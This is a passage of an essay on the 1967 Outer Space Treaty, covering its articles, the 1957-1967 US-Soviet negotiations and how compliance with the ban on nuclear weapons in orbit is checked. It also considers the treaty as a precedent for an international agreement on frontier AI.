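# The 1967 Outer Space Treaty as a precedent for governing advanced AI

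## What the Outer Space Treaty says

The Outer Space Treaty sets the basic rules for what states may do in outer space, on the Moon and on other celestial bodies. Its official title calls it a treaty on "principles", which fits most of the text. The seventeen articles fill about five printed pages, and many are very broad. The Legal Subcommittee of the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS) negotiated the text. The treaty opened for signature in London, Moscow and Washington on 27 January 1967 and entered into force on 10 October that year (United Nations, 2002).

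The treaty often comes up in writing about how to govern advanced AI because two military rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union, accepted binding rules for a new technology while racing each other to the Moon. They did so more than two years before anyone landed there. Whether this is a useful precedent depends a good deal on what the rules require and how much they leave each state to decide.

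### The seventeen articles

Article I makes all states free to explore and use outer space without discrimination, but their activities must be "for the benefit and in the interests of all countries". It has no clause on how a state would share that benefit. Article II, the non-appropriation rule, bars states from acquiring any part of outer space by claim, use, occupation or other means. Under Article III, international law and the UN Charter apply in space as they do on Earth.

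Article IV bars parties from putting nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit or stationing them anywhere else in space. On the Moon and other celestial bodies, it also bans military bases, military manoeuvres and the testing of any type of weapon. Article V obliges parties to help astronauts in distress.

Articles VI to VIII tie activities and objects in space to particular states. Article VI makes a state internationally responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies, which it must authorise and continue to supervise. Article VII makes a state liable for damage that an object does to another party if the state launched the object, procured the launch, or provided the territory or facility for it. Article VIII provides that the state that carries an object on its registry keeps jurisdiction and control over it, and that ownership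 of the object does not change with its location.

Article IX requires parties to act with "due regard" to the interests of other parties and to avoid harmful contamination of celestial bodies. A state with reason to believe that a planned activity would cause potentially harmful interference with the peaceful activities of others must consult before going ahead, but the article gives no other state a veto.

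Articles X to XII are about openness. A party must consider requests from other parties to observe the flight of its space objects (X), and must inform the UN Secretary-General, the public and scientists of what it does in space (XI). It must also open its stations and vehicles on the Moon and other celestial bodies to visitors from other parties, on a reciprocal basis and with reasonable notice (XII). The first two duties are much looser than the bans in Articles II and IV, because a party can consider a request and refuse it, and has to publish only what is "feasible and practicable".

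The last five articles are procedural. Article XIII extends the treaty to joint projects and work done through international organisations, and Article XIV covers signature, ratification and entry into force. Under Article XV, amendments take effect only for the states that accept them. Article XVI lets a party withdraw on one year's notice, and Article XVII gives the Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish texts equal authority.

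### Article V and the rescue of astronauts

Parties must regard astronauts as "envoys of mankind", a phrase with little legal content of its own, but the treaty follows it with specific duties. A party must give all possible assistance to astronauts who have an accident or make an emergency landing on its territory or on the high seas, and must return them safely and promptly to the state where their vehicle is registered. In space, the astronauts of one party must help those of another. Any party that discovers something in space that could endanger astronauts' lives or health must immediately inform the other parties or the UN Secretary-General.

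The Rescue Agreement of 1968 turned these duties into a procedure. The UN General Assembly adopted it in December 1967, about ten weeks after the Outer Space Treaty took effect. A state that learns of a crew in trouble must notify the UN Secretary-General and the "launching authority", meaning the state or organisation responsible for the launch. If it cannot identify and reach the launching authority at once, it must make a public announcement instead. When a crew comes down on a state's territory, that state carries out the rescue. The launching authority must join in if its help would speed up the rescue, but the territorial state directs and controls the search. This matters between rivals because neither has to let the other's search teams operate independently on its soil. The territorial state must then return the crew to the launching authority's representatives, and the agreement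 makes no exception for missions that state objects to.

The rules for fallen hardware are weaker. A state must report any object it finds, but it has to recover the object only on request, and then only by taking the steps "it finds practicable". The launching authority pays for the recovery, whereas no clause covers the cost of rescuing people. If the object may be hazardous, the launching authority must remove the danger under the territorial state's direction.

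The Rescue Agreement also widened the terms of Article V. It refers to "the personnel of a spacecraft" where the treaty refers to "astronauts", and it extends coverage from the high seas to any other place outside a state's jurisdiction. Neither text defines an astronaut, so whether Article V covers a paying passenger is open to argument, and somewhat less so under the Rescue Agreement.

### What the treaty leaves out

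The treaty does not define outer space or set the height at which a state's sovereign airspace ends and the free domain of Article I begins. States are still discussing the question. The UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space's *Report of the Legal Subcommittee on its sixty-fourth session* (2025) records one delegation's proposal for a binding instrument that would set the boundary no higher than 110 kilometres above sea level. Working satellites orbit well above that height, which is probably why states have managed without a definition for so long. Suborbital flights and high-altitude platforms are harder to classify.

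The treaty also has no secretariat, no court and no schedule of penalties. The UN Office for Outer Space Affairs in Vienna does the clerical work for COPUOS, and at the same 2025 session the subcommittee noted that the office lacked the resources to do everything member states had asked of it.

The treaty also has no conference of the parties, the regular meeting at which a treaty's members review it and adopt further rules. COPUOS does part of that job, but it is a UN committee whose membership differs from the treaty's. The Secure World Foundation (2025), a non-profit that works on space policy, counted 86 states that were both parties to the treaty and members of the committee. Another 30 parties had no seat on the committee, and 18 of its members were not parties. COPUOS also works by consensus, which can hold up fairly modest plans. The Secure World Foundation reported that in 2026 the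 committee's members could not agree to hold a UN space summit in 2027 for the treaty's sixtieth anniversary, although many of them supported the idea and Austria offered a significant share of the money.

### Who is bound

The treaty could enter into force only after five governments had ratified it, including the three depositaries, which hold the originals and record who joins. The depositaries were the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union, so the treaty could not bind either the United States or the Soviet Union until both had ratified it.

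The treaty had 116 parties on 1 January 2025, according to the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space's *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (2025). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on principles governing the activities of States* records two more that year, Latvia by accession on 23 May and Malaysia by ratification on 21 October, which brings the total to 118. States that have signed the treaty but not ratified it are not parties. The Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance* counted 23 of them in June 2024.

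When Colombia ratified the treaty in March 2024, it declared that a segment of the geostationary orbit, the ring above the equator where a satellite stays over one spot on the ground, is part of Colombia. Ten states formally objected during 2025, arguing that the claim conflicts with Article II. The United States and Russia objected within five weeks of each other, so the old rivals still agree on at least this rule.

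Many international lawyers think that the core of the treaty, usually taken to be freedom of use and non-appropriation, also binds states that never joined. They argue that it has become customary law, the body of rules that arises when states consistently behave in a certain way because they believe the law requires it. The General Assembly's unanimous adoption of a declaration of the main principles in 1963 supports this view, as does the United Nations' observation that many governments which have not ratified the space treaties "abide by their principles". But that compliance is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of the states outside the treaty cannot launch anything and have had little opportunity to break its rules, and a state may follow a rule because it is convenient. For the more detailed duties, such as opening Moon stations to visitors, there is hardly any state practice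 to serve as evidence. If the lawyers are right about the core, a party that withdrew from the treaty would still be bound by those rules.

### The later treaties, soft law and domestic law

Four later treaties each develop part of the 1967 text. The dates below come from the United Nations edition, and the numbers of parties come from the committee's 2025 count.

| Treaty | Opened for signature | In force | Parties, 1 January 2025 | Subject |
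|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue Agreement | 1968 | 1968 | 100 | Help for crews in distress; return of crews and fallen objects |
| Liability Convention | 1972 | 1972 | 100 | When a launching state must pay for damage, and how to claim |
| Registration Convention | 1975 | 1976 | 76 | National registers of space objects, with details sent to the UN |
| Moon Agreement | 1979 | 1984 | 17 | Use of the Moon and other celestial bodies, including their resources |

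Fewer states have joined the treaties with more specific rules. These treaties also cover different subjects, so specificity may not explain all of the difference.

A treaty is binding under international law on the states that ratify it. Since 1979 COPUOS has turned mostly to soft law, agreed guidelines and principles that are not legally binding. The General Assembly adopted sets of principles on satellite television in 1982, on observing the Earth from space in 1986 and on nuclear power sources in 1992. Soft law can be a step towards a treaty, as the 1963 declaration was, but governments may also prefer not to go further. In April 2026 the American delegate told the Legal Subcommittee that space needs no further binding agreements on fundamental issues, but offered to discuss non-binding principles and guidance, according to an automatic transcript of the meeting, the United Nations' *Committee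 on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*.

The Outer Space Treaty places its duties on states, so a government that wants a satellite company to follow the rules has to write them into national law. Malaysia did this before it ratified the treaty. Its delegate told the same meeting that the Malaysian Space Board Act 2022, in full force since January 2025, provides for the authorisation and continuing supervision of space activities, which Article VI requires.

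An international agreement on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) would also need domestic laws of this kind, because private companies build most of the leading models. It would try to limit how developers train and release those models, for instance by capping compute (the computing power used to train or run a model) or requiring safety tests. It might also ban particular uses, such as giving a model control over nuclear weapons.

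The duty to warn is the part of Article V that would carry over most readily to such an agreement. Parties could promise to tell one another immediately when they find a model behaving in a way that endangers people in other countries. The drafting could follow the Rescue Agreement, which also covers what a state should do when it cannot reach the government concerned. But a state that reports a dangerous model discloses what its own laboratories can build and perhaps how to build it, while a report of a burst of radiation in orbit discloses only a fact about nature. A company can also keep an incident secret, which is harder to do when a crew has landed in another country. An AI version of the duty would therefore have to specify how much a warning must contain, and would need some way of making companies report to their own governments first.

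## How the United States and the Soviet Union reached agreement, 1957–1967

Delegates negotiated the text of the Outer Space Treaty in about five months, from July to December 1966. They were able to work quickly because the United States and the Soviet Union had spent nine years agreeing on smaller things first, mostly in non-binding UN resolutions. Those years are also part of the treaty's precedent for AI diplomacy. By 1966 most of the articles already existed in some form, and the most serious disagreements were about matters that the earlier texts had left open.

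### Sputnik and the right to fly overhead

A state controls the airspace above its territory, but before 1957 it was unclear whether that control extended to satellites. The Soviet Union settled the question, probably unintentionally, by launching Sputnik on 4 October 1957. The satellite passed over many countries without permission, and no government objected, including the American one. No government objected to the American satellites that followed either. *The Province of All Mankind* (Buono 2025), a history of how space became a subject of American diplomacy, describes how the State Department's counsel, Loftus Becker, thought this development suited Washington and wanted to leave it alone and let events shape the law.

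It was easy for other governments not to object to the first satellites, because the United States and the Soviet Union had announced them in advance as contributions to the International Geophysical Year, a research programme of 1957–58 that 67 governments supported (Galloway, 1997, *The United States and the 1967 Treaty on Outer Space*). In 1959 a temporary UN committee concluded that the practice of launching satellites without objection might already have begun to create a rule that any state may explore and use space. The United States and the Soviet Union continued to quarrel over spy satellites for several years, and the treaty does not mention these satellites.

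Lawyers disagreed about how much further to go. Chester Ward, the US Navy's chief lawyer, compared writing a space code in 1957 to writing a highway code without knowing how cars perform. Others feared a repeat of the 1940s, when governments failed to put nuclear weapons under international control before an arms race began. Andrew Haley, the best known of them, wanted states to hand their jurisdiction over space vehicles to a world authority. The diplomats made rules early, but kept them few and general, and left jurisdiction with states.

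### A committee and a first set of principles

In September 1958 President Eisenhower asked the General Assembly to set up a committee on the peaceful uses of space. To show that both American parties supported the idea, he had Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, make the case at the UN that November. The Assembly created a temporary committee the next month, but the Soviet Union boycotted it because Western states and their allies held a majority. The Assembly established a permanent committee, COPUOS, in December 1959, after the two sides had agreed that it would decide by consensus, which meant neither could outvote the other. Even so, COPUOS did not meet until November 1961.

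The Antarctic Treaty also dates from December 1959. Twelve states, including both superpowers, agreed to keep the continent free of military bases and new territorial claims, share their scientific results and open their stations to inspection. Eisenhower cited it as a model in September 1960, when he asked the General Assembly to agree on similar rules for space. He proposed banning national claims on celestial bodies, warlike activities there, and weapons of mass destruction in orbit, and having the UN check every launch in advance. He argued that agreement would never be easier, because no country yet had interests in space to defend. The 1967 treaty includes the three bans but not the launch checks.

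The United States proposed the first set of principles that COPUOS agreed on, and the General Assembly adopted them in December 1961 as resolution 1721. The resolution commended to states the principles that international law and the UN Charter apply in space, that all states are free to explore and use it, and that none may appropriate it. It also encouraged states to voluntarily report their launches to the UN.

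### The agreements of 1963

In July 1962 the United States exploded a nuclear weapon about 400 kilometres above the Pacific, and the radiation it left in orbit damaged several satellites. The Soviet Union also carried out high-altitude tests that year. A nuclear explosion in space could evidently harm nearby satellites from any country. On 5 August 1963 the two governments and the United Kingdom signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

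The test ban did not stop a state from keeping a bomb in orbit without exploding it, but the American government had already decided against doing so. A paper released by the NRO, the agency that runs American spy satellites, quotes Roswell Gilpatric, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, as saying that the United States had no programme to put such weapons in orbit and that starting one would only stimulate a Soviet effort. President Kennedy repeated the policy on 20 September 1963. On 17 October the General Assembly adopted by acclamation resolution 1884, which called on all states not to place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, on celestial bodies or anywhere else in space. The resolution was easier to accept than Eisenhower's version because it did not call for inspection.

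The General Assembly then unanimously adopted resolution 1962, the Declaration of Legal Principles, on 13 December 1963. It repeated the principles of 1961 and added several more, including state responsibility for national activities, liability for damage, consultation over harmful experiments and help for astronauts. *The Evolution of the Outer Space Treaty* (Dembling and Arons, 1967) traces many of the treaty's articles to this declaration. Its first four paragraphs became most of Articles I to III, and its last five became the core of Articles V to IX. Article IV took its ban on orbital weapons from resolution 1884 and its rules for the Moon largely from the Antarctic Treaty.

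The remaining articles, X to XIII, covered tracking stations, reporting, visits and international organisations. The declaration contained little or no text on these subjects, and all four caused difficulties in the 1966 negotiations.

### Johnson's proposal and the two drafts

The Legal Subcommittee of COPUOS spent 1964 and 1965 on two narrower subjects, rescue and liability, and by October 1965 it had almost finished a rescue agreement. Its priorities changed as a Moon landing approached. In December 1965 Arthur Goldberg, the American ambassador to the UN, told the General Assembly that the world would need a treaty on the Moon within a few years. Within weeks the Soviet Luna 9 made the first soft landing on the Moon. State Department officials worried that a crewed landing might come before any binding rule barred territorial claims.

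Johnson, by now president, proposed a treaty in a statement on 7 May 1966. Four days later Goldberg took a written outline of twelve points to the Soviet mission. He later reprinted it in the letter accompanying the American draft, *Draft Treaty Governing the Exploration of the Moon and Other Celestial Bodies* (United Nations, 1966). On 30 May the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, proposed his own treaty for the General Assembly's agenda, based on four principles much like Johnson's. Both governments submitted full drafts on 16 June.

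The Soviet Union had wanted to wait until the General Assembly met in the autumn to start talks. On 17 June it changed its mind and suggested starting before 12 July, the date the United States had proposed. The subcommittee's 28 members met from 12 July to 4 August in Geneva, the Soviets' choice of city, and again from 12 to 16 September in New York. The remaining disputes went to private talks.

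Goldberg later recalled that the two sides were in 80 per cent agreement when the Geneva session began. The fullest account of the other 20 per cent is by Dembling and Arons, both NASA lawyers. Dembling also sat on the American delegation, according to his *Negotiating Issues in Forming the 1967 Treaty on Outer Space* (1997). Dembling and Arons's article draws on the UN's meeting summaries, which give both sides' arguments, but it naturally explains American motives better than Soviet ones.

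### Moon only, or all of space

The American draft covered only the Moon and other celestial bodies. Gromyko's letter of 30 May had the same scope, but the Soviet draft of 16 June covered all of outer space.

The Soviet version won quickly, with support from outside the Eastern bloc from India, Austria, Japan, France and Mexico. Delegates argued that several of the proposed articles would be very hard to apply if they covered only celestial bodies. Goldberg accepted that there was a consensus, and in return the Soviet delegate agreed to consider two American ideas missing from his draft, on reporting and on access to celestial bodies.

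Washington gave up little by making the concession because, as Buono observes, nothing in the wider scope interfered with American plans. Both governments also made sure that the wider scope did not restrict their military satellites. The requirement of exclusively peaceful use still applies only to the Moon and other celestial bodies, not to the rest of outer space. India, Iran, Japan, Brazil and Mexico were among the states that questioned this gap. The Soviet delegate replied that the fully peaceful use of space should be addressed after the treaty.

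### Compulsory or voluntary reporting

The American draft required a state active on a celestial body to report promptly to the UN Secretary-General on what it was doing and where, and to make its findings public. The Soviet delegation offered the same list of information, but only "on a voluntary basis", and cited resolution 1721 as precedent. Canada replied that the resolution had established the idea of reporting and did not stop a treaty from making it compulsory. Australia added that states that had promised to cooperate in science could hardly withhold their results.

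Since 1958, American law had required NASA to publish its results widely, so the United States already largely met the duty it was asking the Soviet Union to accept. The Soviet government also wanted the Secretary-General to have no part in applying the treaty, and for that reason it rejected a Japanese proposal that states should notify him before a potentially harmful experiment.

In New York the Americans offered a compromise that borrowed a phrase from the Antarctic Treaty. States would have to report only "to the extent feasible and practicable", which led to the loose wording of Article XI. The Soviet Union did accept one firm duty, to report dangers to astronauts, but a state can meet it by informing the other parties without telling the Secretary-General.

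### Visits to lunar stations

Under the American draft, all areas of celestial bodies, and all stations and vehicles on them, would be "open at all times" to other states working on a celestial body. The draft followed the inspection article of the Antarctic Treaty, which Goldberg said had caused no difficulties.

The Soviet delegation accepted the principle of open stations but asked that visits take place on a basis of reciprocity and at a time agreed between the two states. It defended the second condition as a safety measure, since an unannounced visitor could endanger a crew. Japan and Italy, which usually sided with the Americans, shared this concern and proposed their own safety language. Goldberg objected that a host could block a visit by never agreeing to a time.

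Reciprocity worried more delegations, partly because the Soviet delegate never properly defined it. A state that did not want to inspect others might claim that it did not have to let them visit. A state with no lunar station might have no right to visit anyone else's, because it had nothing to offer in return. The Italian and Canadian delegates wondered whether a state with one station could visit only one station of a rival that had five.

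The United States agreed to accept the word "reciprocity" if it meant only that a state which had refused a visit could be refused one in turn. It also dropped "at all times" and wrote a new sentence requiring reasonable advance notice, so that the parties could consult and take precautions. Goldberg later told the Senate that advance notice gave the host no veto. The final text partly supports him, since it requires notice and consultation but does not mention consent. However, the article does not include his reading of reciprocity. The treaty gives broader access than the American draft did, since it opens stations to every party, whether or not that party has activities on a celestial body.

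### Equal treatment for tracking stations

A dispute over ground stations nearly prevented the treaty. A satellite soon passes out of range of any single station, so a space power needs sites around the world. At least 20 countries were helping the United States to track its spacecraft, and the Soviet Union had nothing comparable.

The Soviet draft would have required parties to give "equal conditions" to states exploring space. Platon Morozov, who led the Soviet delegation, explained that a country that let one state build a tracking station on its territory would have to give other states the same opportunity, though it could still refuse them all. This was a most-favoured-nation clause, a term from trade agreements in which a benefit given to one partner must be given to the others. In practice, it would have required countries that hosted American stations to open their territory to Soviet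 ones.

Few delegates took the clause seriously until the end of July, when the Soviet Union put it into a separate working paper. In New York, the Soviet Union offered to pay host countries' expenses but also hardened its tone. On 15 September, the N.Z. Press Association's *Russian Demand On Space Shots* reported that it had called the clause a "test of sincerity" and that eleven countries had objected at once.

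The Americans replied that the burden would fall on countries with no space programme. A country that hosted one power's tracking station would have to accept another's, whatever it had received for the first, and its obligations would grow with every new space power. A country that tracked only its own spacecraft would owe nothing, so the clause would reward states for not cooperating. Brazil, Mexico, Japan and Australia, which had tracking agreements with the United States, all opposed the clause. When the two sides met on 22 September, Secretary of State Dean Rusk said that the United States would gladly open tracking facilities on its own soil but could not compel others to do so. He warned that if Moscow insisted on the clause, the two superpowers might be the only states to sign.

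Goldberg offered a promise to "consider" tracking requests. Gromyko called for more imagination, and the Soviet delegation withheld its formal agreement on reporting and visits until the tracking clause was settled. On 4 October it accepted two important American compromises on other points, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for President Johnson*, but the tracking clause was still open. The final Article X obliges a state to consider requests "on a basis of equality" and leaves the terms to agreement between the two states concerned. It kept the Soviet word "equality", but the obligation is essentially the one Goldberg had offered.

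The reasons Moscow gave in are less clear. Buono offers two: the position had become politically untenable, and Soviet officials disliked the idea of American stations on Soviet soil. The second is hard to reconcile with Morozov's explanation that a state had to grant access only if it had granted it to another country. The first seems enough, given how many countries had objected. Buono also describes a trade in which the Soviet Union gave up equal access to tracking stations and got reciprocity and advance notice for visits to lunar stations. But according to Dembling and Arons, the text on visits was more or less settled in September and held up only by the tracking dispute, which would make it less of a trade.

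### What each superpower gave up

Several smaller disputes went to private talks or ended in a quick concession.

| Point | American position | Soviet position | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military equipment on the Moon | Allowed for peaceful purposes | Banned | Allowed for peaceful exploration |
| Military "installations" on the Moon | Leave the word out as too vague | Ban them along with bases and fortifications | Banned |
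| Who may join | Members of the UN or its agencies, parties to the World Court's statute, and states the General Assembly invites | Any state | Any state |
| Who holds the treaty | The UN Secretary-General | Governments to be named | The United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union |

The underlying issue in the last two rows was whether China and East Germany could join, which the American formula would probably have prevented. If the Secretary-General had held the treaty, he would have had to ask the General Assembly which governments counted as states. Because governments could join through any of three capitals, one that Washington did not recognise could join through Moscow. The United States accepted this but declared that its acceptance did not mean it recognised any such government.

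Washington's main aim was to rule out territorial claims before anyone landed on the Moon, and it achieved this almost immediately. The two drafts had nearly identical wording on such claims, and the subcommittee spent only a few minutes on Article II. The American government also wanted a quick success. Rusk told Goldberg that a treaty would show that the superpowers could cooperate despite the Vietnam War, and that moving quickly would help keep communications satellites out of the text. To get a quick agreement, the United States dropped its proposals for a narrower scope, compulsory reporting, unconditional access to lunar stations, limits on who could join, and referral of disputes to the International Court of Justice.

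The Soviet Union failed to get the worldwide tracking network it wanted and lost the dispute over military equipment, but it kept the Secretary-General to a minor role. It also supplied much of the treaty's wording, including nearly all of Articles I to III and V to VIII. This was a smaller victory than it looks, because those articles mostly restated the 1963 declaration. The United States had already accepted that declaration, so American delegates could adopt the Soviet text with minor changes.

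### What developing countries won

UN membership grew from 82 states in 1958 to 123 in 1967, and most of the new members were former colonies. Both superpowers saw that they would need these states' votes. The Soviet draft included a phrase about exploring space for the benefit of all peoples, whatever their level of development, but put it in the preamble, which creates no obligations. Brazil, India and the United Arab Republic (Egypt) were among the states that insisted on moving the phrase into the binding text, and it is now in Article I.

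The words "without discrimination of any kind" in the same article came from the Soviet draft. The American delegate thought them redundant because the article already said "on a basis of equality", but he withdrew his objection after Hungary and Romania defended them. Goldberg later described the article as a safeguard for states with little or no space programme.

The developing countries' larger demands were left out of the treaty. The United Arab Republic wanted space powers to commit to providing facilities to countries without space programmes, and it wanted a ban on hostile propaganda by satellite. India called it "disastrous" that the weapons articles left out conventional arms. Liberia's president, William Tubman, went furthest and urged other African states to lead negotiations for a moratorium of up to ten years on space exploration. He argued that poor countries shared the consequences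 of the space race without any say in it.

Buono lists the ban on national claims, the reference to the UN Charter and the bilateral rule on tracking stations among developing countries' successes. The first two were already in resolution 1721, which the United States had proposed in 1961, and neither superpower opposed them in 1966. Developing countries deserve more credit for the tracking-station rule, though Brazil and Mexico shared it with Australia, Japan and several European states. The smaller states could bargain over tracking stations because the Soviet Union needed their territory. They had nothing similar to offer when they asked for a share of the benefits of space, and they won a phrase in Article I whose meaning the treaty left open.

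### Approval, signature and ratification

On 30 November Goldberg was still reporting unsettled legal questions, including the definition of outer space and the return of astronauts and spacecraft, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the treaty. The two governments reached agreement on 8 December, still without a definition of outer space. Goldberg and Johnson prepared the public announcement by telephone that morning, and the White House released it the same day.

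The General Assembly's Political Committee recommended the text unanimously on 17 December, and the full Assembly endorsed it by acclamation on 19 December. Sixty states signed the treaty on 27 January 1967. In his *Remarks at the Signing of the Treaty on Outer Space* (1967), Johnson called it a "first firm step" towards keeping weapons out of space for good.

The Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to 0 on 25 April, but some senators had raised doubts during the hearings. Strom Thurmond of South Carolina said that the treaty would be a mere scrap of paper to the Soviet Union. Others asked whether it would expose American spy satellites or stop military work in space. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, assured them that military work would continue and probably increase, since the United States would need better satellites to watch for violations. His support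 made it easier for doubters to vote yes, and Buono thinks that no senator wanted to be seen voting against peace in space. The Presidium of the Supreme Soviet approved the treaty on 18 May.

### What historians make of it

According to Buono, the historian Hal Brands sees the treaty as part of the Johnson administration's successful campaign against the arms race. On this view, the treaty's main value was to create an atmosphere in which more ambitious agreements became possible, such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the missile treaties of the 1970s. Those agreements did come later, and officials at the time hoped for this effect. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, called the treaty a good omen for the non-proliferation talks. But the record of 1966 does not show that the later agreements depended on the space treaty. Both governments had other strong reasons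 to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and they had already signed an arms control treaty, the test ban.

Walter McDougall, another historian, thought the treaty "all show and no substance" as a way of making space a sanctuary from war, though he granted that it helped to open space to developing countries. Much of the record supports him. Gilpatric had ruled out orbital weapons for the United States before any resolution called for it. Both governments found military satellites useful and left them alone. The ban on bases and weapons tests covers only celestial bodies, where nobody had built bases or tested weapons. The clause that came closest to ending the talks was about tracking stations, which also supports his view, because governments tend to fight hardest over terms that would make them give something up.

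Still, the treaty had some substance. Air Force leaders had hoped throughout the 1960s to move war into space, and some thought of the Moon as a battlefield. The treaty closed off options they wanted to keep, at a time when their government gave up little by doing so. Its rules would also still bind both states if their interests changed, although either could withdraw.

The political scientist Everett Dolman calls the treaty a slick manoeuvre that gave the United States time and checked Soviet expansion. He describes the negotiations as a contest to look more cooperative than the other side. That description fits May and June 1966, when each government hurried to present nearly the same proposal as its own. It also fits the tracking dispute, in which Moscow appealed to equality to seek a network for itself. There is less evidence that the treaty checked Soviet expansion. Moscow claimed no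 territory when a Soviet probe carrying the Soviet flag struck the Moon in 1959. Its own draft banned such claims, and it wanted the treaty to cover more of space than Washington had proposed. Rivalry between the two powers also cannot explain why the Soviet Union lost the dispute over tracking stations, in which a dozen smaller states opposed it.

Buono's own position lies between these. He sees the treaty as the product of a decade of legal and political work, and as a compromise between the military interests of the space powers and the hopes of everyone else that left weapons in orbit largely unrestricted, except for weapons of mass destruction. This view fits the documents best, since much of the treaty's text comes from earlier resolutions. He is less convincing when he links the treaty to utopian thinkers such as Haley. The negotiators borrowed from the Antarctic Treaty and their own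 resolutions, and saw no need for a world authority. The New York lawyer William Hyman drafted a "Magna Carta of Space" that would have banned war in space forever, but it made no progress after reaching the UN in 1961.

Buono also suggests that without the treaty the superpowers might have pursued the Air Force's vision of armed space. He presents this as reasonable speculation, and the negotiating record doesn't show whether he is right. Better evidence would be a government that wanted a weapon the treaty restricts but held back because of the treaty. The closest case is a Soviet system for delivering nuclear warheads by way of orbit, which had its first fully successful test two days before the treaty was signed.

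## The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit and how compliance is checked

Article IV, the treaty's arms control clause, has two paragraphs. The first bans basing nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction anywhere in space. The second bans most military activity on the Moon and other celestial bodies, but it does not apply to the space between them, where armed forces operate. The treaty lets parties check compliance on the Moon by inspecting stations there, though none has been built yet. It gives them no right to look inside a satellite.

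### What Article IV bans

The first paragraph of Article IV, reproduced in NTI's *Outer Space Treaty* (1967), bars parties from placing any object carrying a weapon of mass destruction in orbit around the Earth. It also bars them from installing such weapons on celestial bodies or stationing them in space "in any other manner". The last phrase covers, for example, a warhead circling the Moon.

All three verbs describe leaving a weapon somewhere. A ballistic missile passes through space on its way to a target but does not stay there, so Article IV does not cover it. A ban that covered such missiles would have outlawed the main nuclear forces of both superpowers. The ban also applies to an object in orbit only if it is "carrying" the weapon, so a state may design and build an orbital bomb, keep it in a warehouse and put an empty version into orbit without violating the article.

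The treaty does not define a weapon of mass destruction. In *Weapon of Mass Destruction* (1967), an extract from his Senate testimony, Goldberg described it as a weapon that could annihilate on a scale comparable to a nuclear one, and gave bacteriological weapons as an example. He said the term did not cover conventional weapons. Senator Frank Carlson then asked about an idea he had heard for a satellite that would keep Vietnam lit all night, and Goldberg replied that the article would not apply.

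The second paragraph reserves the Moon and other celestial bodies "exclusively for peaceful purposes". It forbids military bases, installations, fortifications and manoeuvres there, as well as tests of any type of weapon. Military personnel may go for scientific or other peaceful work, an exception both superpowers needed because many of their astronauts were military officers. The list does not mention storing conventional weapons on the Moon, so a state that objected to this would have to rely on the general words about peaceful purposes.

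| | In orbit and elsewhere in open space | On the Moon and other celestial bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction | Banned | Banned |
| Conventional weapons | Allowed | Tests banned; keeping them is doubtful |
| Military satellites or bases | Allowed | Bases, installations and fortifications banned |
| Military manoeuvres | Allowed | Banned |
| Military personnel | Allowed | Allowed for peaceful work |

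The treaty leaves states free to put conventional weapons in orbit, and the Soviet Union did so. In the 1970s it test-fired an aircraft cannon from its Salyut-3 space station. *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves* (Barentine and Venkatesan, 2026) calls the cannon the only space-to-space weapon known to have reached orbit. Other rules limit what a state may do with such a weapon. When President Johnson sent the treaty to the Senate, he told senators that no one could use space to begin a war. That rule comes from the UN Charter, which Article III extends to space. Article IV adds nothing to it for conventional arms.

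### How parties can check

Article XII gives states the right to visit each other's lunar stations, but no state has used it for an inspection because there has been no station to visit. The article does not cover satellites, and nothing in the treaty gives states the right to inspect each other's launch pads or rocket factories. Under Article X, a state can even refuse a request to observe a flight.

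Governments therefore depend on national technical means to check the ban in orbit. These are their own satellites, radars and other sensors, which work without entering another state's territory. They can detect a launch and measure the resulting orbit, and they may pick up the spacecraft's radio signals, but they can't reliably show whether the spacecraft contains a warhead. Inspectors could look for one before launch, but the treaty's negotiators left out Eisenhower's proposal for launch checks.

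General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in March 1967 that the United States would have to work harder on detecting and verifying nuclear weapons in orbit, and that it had to be able to deal with them "with or without a treaty". Senator Strom Thurmond quoted this testimony in a November speech that survives in the CIA's files as *The Orbital Bombing System* (1967). Wheeler still supported the treaty, but he treated it as an addition to American defences and did not ask senators to trust the Soviet Union.

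The administration could accept the risk because it thought a few hidden bombs would make little difference. Defence Secretary McNamara explained why in a press briefing on Soviet weapons six months after the Senate vote (*News Conference of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara*, 1967). He said that leaving a bomb in orbit would expose it to attack and give the United States extra warning. One bomb would also be useless against the American bomber force's roughly 40 bases. Destroying them would take a very substantial number of warheads, and he thought Moscow clearly would not put that many into orbit. Even after a complete surprise attack, he said, the United States could strike back and destroy the attacker.

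On this reasoning, American sensors could miss some bombs as long as they gave warning of a deployment large enough to change the military balance, which would have involved many launches. Thurmond was not persuaded. He argued that weapons in orbit could be used for terror and blackmail even if they were inefficient, and that Soviet leaders might overrate them and act on that mistake.

The 1967 treaty did not protect the satellites used to check compliance. According to Buono's history (Cornell University Press), the superpowers agreed in 1972 not to interfere with satellites that monitored arms control agreements, as part of their first accord on limiting strategic arms.

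### The Soviet orbital bombardment system

When the Soviet Union signed the treaty, it was already testing a weapon close to the limit of what Article IV allowed. American officials called it the fractional orbital bombardment system. An ordinary intercontinental missile climbs to about 1,300 kilometres and falls towards its target along an arc fixed soon after launch. The Soviet weapon instead entered an orbit about 160 kilometres up, then fired a rocket engine to slow down and drop out of orbit before completing a circuit.

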